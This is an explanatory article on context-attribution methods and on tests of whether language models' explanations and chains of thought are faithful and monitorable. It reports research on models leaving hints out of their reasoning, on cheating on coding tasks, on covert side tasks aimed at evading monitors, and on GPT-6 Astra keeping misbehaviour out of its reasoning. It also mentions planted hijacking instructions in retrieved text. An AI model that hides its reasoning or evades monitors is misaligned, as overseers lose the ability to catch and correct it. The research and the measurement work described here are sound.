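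Three passages can be added in six orders. Passage A adds 2 in the two orders where it comes first, 0 when it follows only B, 3 when it follows only C, and 1 in the two orders where it comes last. The total over the six orders is 9, so A's Shapley value is 9/6 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 1 for B and 0.5 for C. Passage B now gets credit for its date, and C, which has no date, gets less than A or B.

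The three values add up to 3, the difference in v between the full prompt and the empty one. Shapley values always add up to this difference, and a passage that never changes v always gets zero. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) relies on both properties to divide a model's prediction among the claims in its stated rationale. But these properties don't make the Shapley value the right score for every purpose. Someone who wants to shorten the prompt needs to know that deleting B does not lower v, which B's Shapley value of 1 does not show.

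*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, for predictive models in general, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the features are collinear, meaning they carry much the same information. If the prompt contained only A and B, there would be no good reason to rank either above the other.

A linear surrogate is a simple formula that imitates the model's response to edits. With a = 1 if passage A is present and 0 if it is absent, and likewise for b and c:

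predicted v = constant + w(A) × a + w(B) × b + w(C) × c

The evaluator tries various sets of passages, fits the weights to the results and uses those weights as the scores. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, gives prompts closer to the original more influence on the fit. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, draws sets of sources at random, with every set equally likely, and fits the weights with LASSO. LASSO minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes small weights to exactly zero.

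Fitting the formula to all eight rows of the example, without a penalty, gives weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and a constant of 0.25. These weights match the Shapley values only by coincidence, since the two methods generally weight the sets differently. The formula accounts for about 74% of the variation in v. It misses the rest because it can only add effects together. For example, with only A and B present, it predicts 2.75, but the true value is 2.

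The penalty lets ContextCite work with few edited versions of the prompt. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, about the weather in Antarctica, the prompt contained 98 sentences and the method used 32 edited versions. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 observations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that LASSO can estimate them because a model often relies on only a few sources when it writes a given passage.

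### When the API returns only text

All these calculations use the probability of the original answer after the prompt is edited. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can feed it that answer and read off the probability. An API that reports log-probabilities only for the text it has just generated is less useful, because the model may write a different answer after the edit. Another problem with reasoning models is that each edit can also change the chain of thought.

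An evaluator who can't read the probabilities of a short answer can estimate them by sampling the model repeatedly and counting how often the answer appears. In the bridge example, 100 samples with the full prompt and 100 without A estimate A's leave-one-out score with a standard error of about 0.56. The true score is 1, so the estimate would often be indistinguishable from zero. With 1,000 samples of each, the standard error falls to about 0.18. Sampling all eight sets 1,000 times each takes 8,000 requests, while an evaluator who can read the probabilities needs only eight.

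Counting fails for long answers because the model almost never writes the same paragraph twice. The usual alternative is to measure how similar the new text is to the old. MExGen, the method introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), can use several scalarizers, which are functions that turn the output into a number. One compares the two texts' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. BERTScore uses a small language model to compare the texts, while BARTScore uses another to estimate how probable the old text is given the new one. Another scalarizer uses an entailment model to judge whether one text logically follows from the other.

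These scalarizers produce different rankings. On a summarisation task where the researchers could also see the probabilities, BERTScore gave the attributions closest to those based on log-probability. Log-probability attributions did best across the different checks, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probability where it is available. In their survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company judged the BERTScore explanations to be more faithful than the log-probability ones. The participants couldn't see what had caused the summaries, so their judgments are evidence about plausibility.

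Text similarity also introduces noise. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) models the variance of a summary's score as the variance from writing the summary plus the variance from grading it, and both affect the Shapley values. *llmSHAP* (2025) adds that some of the Shapley value's guarantees can fail when the model's outputs are random. For example, if the evaluator measures the same set of passages twice and gets different numbers, the values may no longer add up to the total. Storing and reusing each result restores consistency, but an unrepresentative first result then stays in the calculation.

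### How many queries it takes

Leave-one-out requires one query for the full prompt and one for each passage. Exact Shapley values require a query for every possible set of passages, which is 2ⁿ queries for n passages, or more than a million for 20. In practice, evaluators estimate the values from random orders of the passages. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the standard error takes four times as many orders. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* uses Leverage SHAP, a more efficient sampler with a guarantee on the number of samples needed for a given precision.

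By default, LIME uses thousands of edited versions of a prompt, however long the prompt is. C-LIME, MExGen's version of LIME, uses a fixed number per unit of text, such as ten, and changes only a few units at a time. MExGen can also score whole sentences first, and then score only the words in the highest-scoring sentences. For a prompt of 50 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out takes 1,001 queries if it scores every word, but 91 if it scores the sentences first and then the words in the top two. As with leave-one-out in general, redundant text can be missed. If two sentences are redundant, both may score near zero in the first round, and their words will then never be scored.

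*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation by grouping text in a similar way and using a smaller model in place of the large one. It reports that the scores become less faithful as the replacement model gets smaller. *TracLLM* (2025) uses a guided search to find the influential texts in a very long prompt, such as a malicious instruction in a retrieved document.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found how far such savings can go for leave-one-out. They replace deletion with a dial for each token, which runs from fully present to fully suppressed. Their key assumption is stability: complicated joint effects of turning many dials must fade quickly. In that case, the number of evaluations needed to estimate every score to within an error of about ε is proportional to

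√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The formula does not include prompt length, so for ε = 0.01 it gives about 215, times a constant, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumption, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, except testing every token when the prompt is short. Their algorithm is white-box because it needs gradients, and they tried it on a small model with one billion parameters. The lower bound applies even to evaluators with gradients, so it also applies to those without them.

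None of this helps with effects that belong to a combination of passages. In the bridge example, a short formula reproduces all eight values exactly:

v = 2a + 2b − 2ab + ac

The term −2ab represents the redundancy between A and B, which together are worth 2 instead of 4. The term ac represents a synergy, because C adds something only when A is present. A list of three scores, one each for A, B and C, cannot express both the redundancy and the synergy.

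Finding interactions between parts of a long prompt is hard because there are so many candidates. A hundred passages form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles inputs with about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier interaction methods were limited to around 20. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find them. It still needs about 20,000 queries for 100 parts.

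Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when several parts have an important interaction, smaller groups of those parts usually do too. For the strongest interactions in their tests, over 80% of the combinations left after removing one part were also among the strongest. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method, can learn patterns like this from little data. ProxySPEX therefore queries the model on random edits, fits the trees to the results and extracts the interactions from them. On average, it predicted the effects of new edits about 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate. In two of the tasks, about 200 interactions were enough to describe the model's behaviour on one input, but that is a lot for a person to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also reports that researchers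 find the more complex combinations hard to interpret.

The query counts in the table assume that each query returns a probability. An evaluator who has to estimate probabilities by sampling must multiply these counts by the number of samples per estimate.

| Method | Queries for n passages | Queries for 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 101 |
| Exact Shapley | 2ⁿ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
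| Shapley from 100 random orders | 100(n − 1) + 2 | 9,902 |
| C-LIME with 10 edits per passage | 10n | 1,000 |
| ContextCite | chosen by the user | 32 to 256 in its tests |
| SPEX | depends on the interactions sought | about 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 times n log₂ n | about 1,300 to 5,300 |

### Testing an attribution

The standard tests of an attribution check whether it predicts the effects of further edits. Comprehensiveness measures how much v falls when the evaluator removes the passages that the attribution ranks highest. Sufficiency measures how much v falls when the evaluator keeps only those passages. If K is the set of top passages:

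comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without K)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(K)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero, but the two can conflict. In the bridge example, leave-one-out does better on sufficiency and Shapley values do better on comprehensiveness. The top two passages by leave-one-out are A and C. Keeping only these leaves v unchanged, so sufficiency is 0, but removing them lowers v by only 1 because B remains. The top two by Shapley value are A and B. Removing them lowers v by 3, the most possible, but keeping only them lowers v by 1.

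Some papers reverse the direction of the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the original statement remains in newly generated text, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good. The difference between the two scores is the faithfulness gap.

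Both tests measure only the top of the ranking. To test all the scores, the evaluator can remove random sets of passages, predict each result by adding up the scores of the passages that remain, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this test, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Over the eight sets in the example, the correlation is 0.75 for leave-one-out and about 0.85 for Shapley. Butler and colleagues instead use R², the share of variation in the results that the predictions explain. They report that on long inputs SHAP, a popular family of Shapley approximations, can have an R² below zero, which means its predictions are worse than predicting the average every time.

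### Recent benchmark results

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and a fourth method, TokenShapley, which calculates its scores from the model's internal states. The paper tests them on open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the table shows the results for Qwen3 8B. The first two columns come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. The last column comes from a set of cybersecurity questions and combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both measured by whether the model answers correctly.

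| Method | Fall in log-probability after removing the top passage | LDS | Combined score from correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 45.2 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| AttriBoT | 92.2 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| TracLLM | 88.7 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| TokenShapley | 3.5 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

A different method wins each of the three tests, and two of the results are easy to explain. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, which by definition picks the passage with the largest individual effect. ContextCite trains on random removals, which LDS also uses to test it. Trinh and colleagues conclude that such tests favour the methods that resemble them.

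The same researchers tested what happens when a model has already learned a passage's content. They fine-tuned each model on cybersecurity text, then asked questions with six passages in the prompt, three from that text and three from material left out of the fine-tuning. After the fine-tuning, the methods' rankings overlapped with their earlier ones by only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means no change. When the researchers adapted the methods to label each passage as already learned or new, none did noticeably better than chance.

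Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a model learned the date of the bridge in training, removing the encyclopedia entry has little effect on the answer, and a low contributive score is correct. But discarding the entry as irrelevant would be a mistake, since a reader might still need it to check the answer.

Rezaee and colleagues' results suggest that attribution can be nearly as accurate without access to probabilities. They had Llama 3.1 8B write short biographies from lists of facts and used an entailment model to measure the faithfulness gap. LIME scored 0.149 with log-probabilities and 0.131 with text alone, leave-one-out with log-probabilities scored 0.123, and random selection scored −0.244. However, text-only LIME needed 1,000 queries for each prompt. They also trained a small network to predict the attribution scores. It scored 0.108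 and needed 20,000 queries in advance but none afterwards, so it uses fewer queries than text-only LIME when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. Because the network learns from other prompts and never tests the one being explained, it may miss a case where the model behaves unusually.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers compared texts. Matching words between the facts and the biography scored 0.060 by entailment, well below text-only LIME, but 0.725 by log-probability, above text-only LIME's 0.421.

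Attribution may be most reliable when one part of the prompt has a large effect on the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in retrieved text that hijacked the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

### Edited prompts may be unlike anything the model has seen

Deleting words from a prompt can leave text that nobody would write, so if the answer changes, the cause may be the broken text and not the missing information. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) is an early paper devoted to it. *Noiser* (2025) argues that even small changes to text can destabilise a model's predictions. It instead adds slight noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, which requires internal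 access.

With black-box access, the simplest way to answer this objection is to edit whole passages rather than single words. A prompt with two search results instead of three is still ordinary, so the objection is much weaker. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that, for this reason, lets developers choose which units to edit and what to replace them with.

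Another reply is to replace text instead of deleting it. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses language models to write natural substitutes, and finds this especially useful for off-the-shelf models, which are more sensitive to corrupted input than models fine-tuned for the task. But a substitute adds new information. If the evaluator replaces the engineer's letter with one that gives the year as 1931, the fall in v reflects both the loss of the old evidence and the effect of the new. Deleting or replacing an irrelevant passage of similar length is an easy control, since any change in the answer then comes from the editing itself. This control would not detect a model that identifies edited prompts as a test and answers evaluators differently.

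### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more fundamental limit on methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both conditions, as does integrated gradients, a white-box method.

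Suppose a bank's model has one input, income, and gives an applicant a 50% chance of a loan. The average chance over the baseline applicants is also 50%, so by completeness the score for income must be zero. The score would be zero whether a slightly higher income raised the applicant's chance, lowered it or left it unchanged. The proof generalises this by showing that for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both, because changing the model's behaviour far from the input changes the average without changing the behaviour nearby.

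The theorem expresses this as a limit on tests. Someone uses the score to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second when it is true, and specificity is the chance of accepting the first when it is true, each taken for the worst case among the possible models. For any rule that uses only the score:

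specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, so no such rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

This result describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on neural networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. None of the experiments involved language models.

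The theorem also assumes inputs that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover passages that are either present or absent. But the same ambiguity arises with such passages. A second model whose log-odds are exactly 1.5a + b + 0.5c has Shapley values of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the same as the model in the bridge example. Removing B from the full prompt lowers v by 1 in the second model but has no effect in the bridge example, so a user can't tell from the Shapley values whether the answer depends on B being there.

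Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about that. This can take many queries. In their example, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten continuous features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to catch over 90% of the cases where it does. Testing a passage can take very few. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model would still answer "1932" without the encyclopedia entry can delete the entry and ask again.

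## Testing a model's own explanations and written reasoning

An evaluator can also ask the model why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Most tests of these explanations and reasoning need only black-box access, plus the raw chain of thought for reasoning models. As with attribution, the evaluator changes something and asks again, and then also checks whether the model's explanation mentions the effect of the change.

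### The hint test

In the hint test, the evaluator asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

hint score = switched answers whose explanation mentions the cue / all switched answers

For example, if a hint makes the model change its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its explanations for 50 of those 200 answers mention the hint, the score is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because nothing shows that the hint affected them.

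Turpin and colleagues (2023) made the test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with misleading cues. In one version, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was "A". In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

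Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some of their six kinds of hint were innocent, such as a user's suggestion, and others involved misconduct, such as a message that revealed the answer and said someone had obtained it without permission. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. For hints that involved misconduct, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two question sets. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity probably doesn't explain the omissions.

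The Anthropic team corrected for answers that switch by chance. Suppose each question has four options, 20% of answers switch to the hinted option, and 4% switch from one unhinted option to another. Each original answer has two other unhinted options, so about 2% of answers switch to each by chance, and presumably about 2% switch to the hinted option by chance too. The hint therefore explains about 18 of the 20 points, or 90% of the switches to the hinted option, and a raw score of 25% becomes 25/0.9, or about 28%.

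A low score is good evidence that explanations leave out real causes. It is weaker evidence about how a model writes when it has to work through a hard problem, because copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When they changed the hints so that a model had to calculate the answer from them, the models revealed the hints far more often.

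### Editing the question

Counterfactual tests change the ordinary content of a question instead of adding a hint. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova and colleagues inserted words into a question and counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer changed but the explanation didn't mention the new words. A model can pass this test just by repeating the whole question in every explanation.

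Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* by asking whether the model mentions the edits that matter more often than those that don't. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 edits, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 |
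| Answer unchanged | 20 | 60 |

The phi coefficient, a standard measure of correlation for a table of this kind, is

φ = (15 × 60 − 5 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) ≈ 0.42

A model that mentions every edit gets no credit, because its mentions don't show which edits changed the answer. An earlier version of this test needed token probabilities to measure how much each edit affected the model's predictions, but this one needs only the answers. Across 75 models from 13 families, larger and more capable models tended to have more faithful explanations.

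Evaluators can also test for unfaithful reasoning without planted words. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that a bias towards "yes" preceded the argument. The contradiction rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. The same Claude model left out three quarters of the hints, so a low rate of one kind of unfaithfulness does not guarantee a low rate of another.

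### Truncating or corrupting the reasoning

A model could also settle on an answer before it writes its chain of thought, in which case the written reasoning would not affect the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there and checked whether the final answer changed.

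They plotted the share of answers that already matched the final one against the share of the reasoning that the model was given. If the model's answer never changes, the curve runs along the top of the graph and the area above it is zero. A larger area means the answer depends more on the written reasoning. In the truncation test, the area was 0.44 for a set of algebra word problems and 0.02 for easy science questions.

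An area near zero may just mean that the question is too easy to need reasoning. A large area shows that the text affects the answer, but the model might still be using the text in a way its literal meaning doesn't convey. The test is therefore better at finding reasoning the model didn't need than at confirming that the reasoning is an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

It also requires the evaluator to insert text into the model's chain of thought. Outsiders can now do this with open-weight models, but not with current Claude models or OpenAI's hosted models.

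### Predicting the model from its explanation

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do with new inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives an example. If a model's output states that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even if it sounded convincing.

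*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns this idea into a score, the normalised simulatability gain. Other language models act as the readers and predict the tested model's answers to related questions, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

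If readers predict 70% of the answers correctly without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. The paper tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models, on about 7,000 edited questions about health, business and ethics, and found gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped readers more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outside observer could not have guessed from the question and answer. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were seriously misleading.

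### Consistency or faithfulness

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) argue that most of these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another, rather than faithfulness. Faithfulness depends on the process inside the model, but the tests compare only outputs, such as the answers before and after an edit. Two models with quite different internal processes could produce the same outputs, so no test of this kind can show which process an explanation describes. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on the same 11 models, the results often disagreed, which would be odd if all the tests measured the same quality.

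Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, which computes two sets of Shapley values for the words of the prompt, one for the answer and one for the explanation, and compares them. The score is high if the model relied on the same words for both. Computing it requires token probabilities. They present CC-SHAP as a better measure of self-consistency and don't claim that it solves faithfulness.

The objection is strongest against high scores. A model that mentions a hint whenever it sees one would get 100% on the hint test, including on questions where it would have changed its answer without the hint. Low scores are harder to dismiss, because if a doctor's guess changes the answer and the explanation never mentions it, the reader is missing something important, whatever happened inside the model.

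One reply is that predictive value is useful in itself. If a model's explanations let a hospital predict when the model will defer to a doctor's guess, the hospital can act on that prediction without understanding the model's internals. But a test shows how well explanations predict behavior only on the kinds of questions it includes. An explanation could help readers predict the model's behavior in thousands of ordinary cases and leave out the rare trigger that matters most.

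### Monitorability as a metric

Companies increasingly use one language model, the monitor, to watch another as it works on long tasks, and they need to know whether the monitor will catch misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, released by OpenAI in December 2025) argues that the monitor can do this even if the other model's written reasoning is not faithful. Monitorability depends on both the model and its monitor. It is low if the model reasons faithfully in French and the monitor can't read French. Incomplete reasoning can still be highly monitorable if it always contains a phrase that reveals the misbehaviour.

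Their metric, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the property that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without the property that it does not flag. Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 200 coding tasks, and the monitor flags 40 of those 50 runs and 15 of the 150 honest ones. TPR is 0.8 and TNR is 0.9, so the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. Flagging each run with 50% probability scores 0.25 on average, the most that random flagging can achieve.

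Multiplying the rates gives a score that does not depend on how often a model misbehaves, which varies between models. If a second model cheats in only 10 of 200 tasks and the monitor performs exactly as well, g-mean² is still 0.72. F1, a common score that combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that are real, would fall from 0.76 to 0.43, making the second model appear harder to monitor merely because it behaves better. However, g-mean², like AUROC, does not reflect how many of the alarms would be false if misbehaviour were rare.

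Guan and colleagues use three kinds of evaluation. In outcome evaluations, the model's actions show whether it misbehaved. If a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, for example, the model must have cheated. In process evaluations, the model solves a problem with only a few known solutions, and the monitor looks for one of them in the reasoning. Intervention evaluations are a version of the hint test, but need a different formula because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused.

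Take their example of a question with four options. Without a hint, the model guesses, so it picks the option in question 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of the time. The evaluator sees only the 25% and the 85%. The difference, 60 points, is the smallest share of runs in which the hint can have been the cause, assuming that it never puts the model off. So at least 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, of the hinted answers were due to the hint, and a monitor that flags at least that share gets full marks for sensitivity. If it flags 60%, its adjusted TPR is 0.60/0.71, or 0.85. The final score multiplies this by the geometric mean of the two true-negative rates, one from runs with the hint and one from runs without:

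g-mean² = adjusted TPR × √(TNR with hint × TNR without hint)

If both true-negative rates are 0.9, the score is about 0.77. The adjustment is lenient. The hint caused 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the hinted answers in this example, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the real cases and still get the maximum sensitivity score. Guan and colleagues recommend questions that the model would rarely answer in the hinted way by chance, which makes the adjustment less lenient. They also wrote cases in which a model mentions a hint without relying on it, and their monitor rarely flagged these, which partly addresses the concern about models that mention everything.

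OpenAI's main finding was that monitors generally detected more when a model reasoned for longer. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought also did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Asking the model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its replies, also helped. Anthropic's finding that chains of thought without the hint were longer does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because Anthropic compared different answers from a model at a single setting, while OpenAI changed how much the model reasoned. A developer can apply OpenAI's finding by running a smaller model with more reasoning in place of a larger one with less. The two can be equally capable, and the smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run.

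All the monitors in the paper were OpenAI models, which may read the style of other OpenAI models more easily. This could have inflated the scores of OpenAI's models relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which was the lowest from reasoning alone.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

The same comparison left out Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and the Claude 4 models because their APIs return only summaries of the reasoning. In January 2026, METR published an experiment, with help from OpenAI, that gives some idea of what an evaluator loses without the raw text.

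METR gave models a main software task together with an unrelated side task to carry out discreetly. A monitor, which knew only about the main task, read the record of each run and rated how suspicious it was. METR set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs, which makes the results easier to interpret than an AUROC. On average, monitors caught 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks when they could not see its reasoning, and 80% when they could see the raw text. The share that escaped fell from 48% to 20%. (METR's opening summary gives the gain as more than 50 percentage points. The detailed figures imply 28 points, which is a relative increase of about 54%, so the summary probably confuses the two.)

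METR also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which it had only summaries of the reasoning, and these made less difference. Summaries may still be useful, because monitors already caught Sonnet 4.5 very often without any reasoning, which left less room to improve. METR also counted only runs in which the side task succeeded and the monitor could process the record, so the two models' results come from different mixtures of tasks and are not directly comparable. A fair test would compare how well the same monitors perform with raw and with summarised reasoning from the same runs. METR had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and it calls the results preliminary.

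Summaries can also be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in some long simulated cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was missing up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it expected from the API. Uneven access to raw reasoning also complicates comparisons over time. According to the same document, Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, saw GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing. It had never had access to the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use an older model, GPT-5.5, as its baseline.

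### A weakening signal

In July 2025, about forty researchers from leading companies and institutes warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models' written reasoning was a useful source of evidence but might not last. They asked developers to test for monitorability and publish the results in system cards, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) made a similar recommendation on behalf of the industry. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

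Six months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a substantial decrease. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's g-mean² from reasoning alone was lower than Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed at greater lengths and almost closed in several evaluations.

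The gap did not close in a hint test that closely resembles the pneumonia example. The model receives a patient's case with or without the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. The guess shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought often gave what looked like an independent medical argument. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the patient's guess more often than its predecessor's did. An evaluator who read only the answers would have judged Astra more open than its predecessor, while one who read only the reasoning would have judged it less open.

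AISI also found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with more unclear phrases. A related measure, controllability, is the share of instructions about its own chain of thought that a model follows, such as to write only in lowercase. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed 60.9% of these instructions, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't control the style of its reasoning probably can't control what the reasoning reveals. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra can keep some misbehaviour out of its reasoning when told to, but not on problems it can solve only by writing the reasoning down.

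Training can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. If a developer tries to penalise shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to the reasoning, the model could learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. A monitor that counted only the shortcuts mentioned would then wrongly record an improvement in behaviour. Guan and colleagues deliberately applied this kind of pressure in two training runs. In the first, they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the model wrote much less. In the second, they penalised the reasoning for mentioning any of three topics, including cheating on tasks, and monitorability fell slightly in only one of 13 evaluations. They suspect that those topics seldom came up during training. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers,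 other things being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice".

OpenAI is fairly confident that direct pressure of this kind did not cause Astra's decline. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, point to more ordinary causes. As a model gets better at predicting text, it can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can increase its control over its reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. A year earlier, Guan and colleagues measured monitorability directly and found no material harm from ordinary reinforcement learning, but they examined only two such training runs. Pachocki and colleagues instead used two proxies that they call imperfect, a model's ability without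 written reasoning and its control over that reasoning. They nevertheless expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report of December 2026 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Problems solved with no written reasoning

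A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has nothing to read if the model doesn't need to write any. Evaluators therefore measure how difficult a problem the model can solve without written reasoning. They make the model answer immediately, record which problems it solves, and find the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. They measure difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to solve the problem, so the result is called a time horizon.

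| Estimate | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, competition maths, September 2026 | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| AISI, competition maths, December 2026 | about 40 minutes | at most about 6 minutes |
| Separate estimate, 31 mixed benchmarks | 8 minutes to 1 hour | 3 minutes (GPT-5.5) |

The first row is from OpenAI's system card, where AISI cautions that the figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. The second is from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. The third is from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which gives 15 to 40 minutes as the most likely range.

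The range in the third row is wide because the tests had too few long problems to show where Astra starts to fail. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks in the wider suite. Fitting a curve to the real results alone gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. To make up for the lack of long problems, the evaluators added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would solve none of them. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. The assumption is plausible, since Astra did poorly on some much shorter puzzles, but the estimate depends heavily on it. Varying the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks moved the median estimate between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

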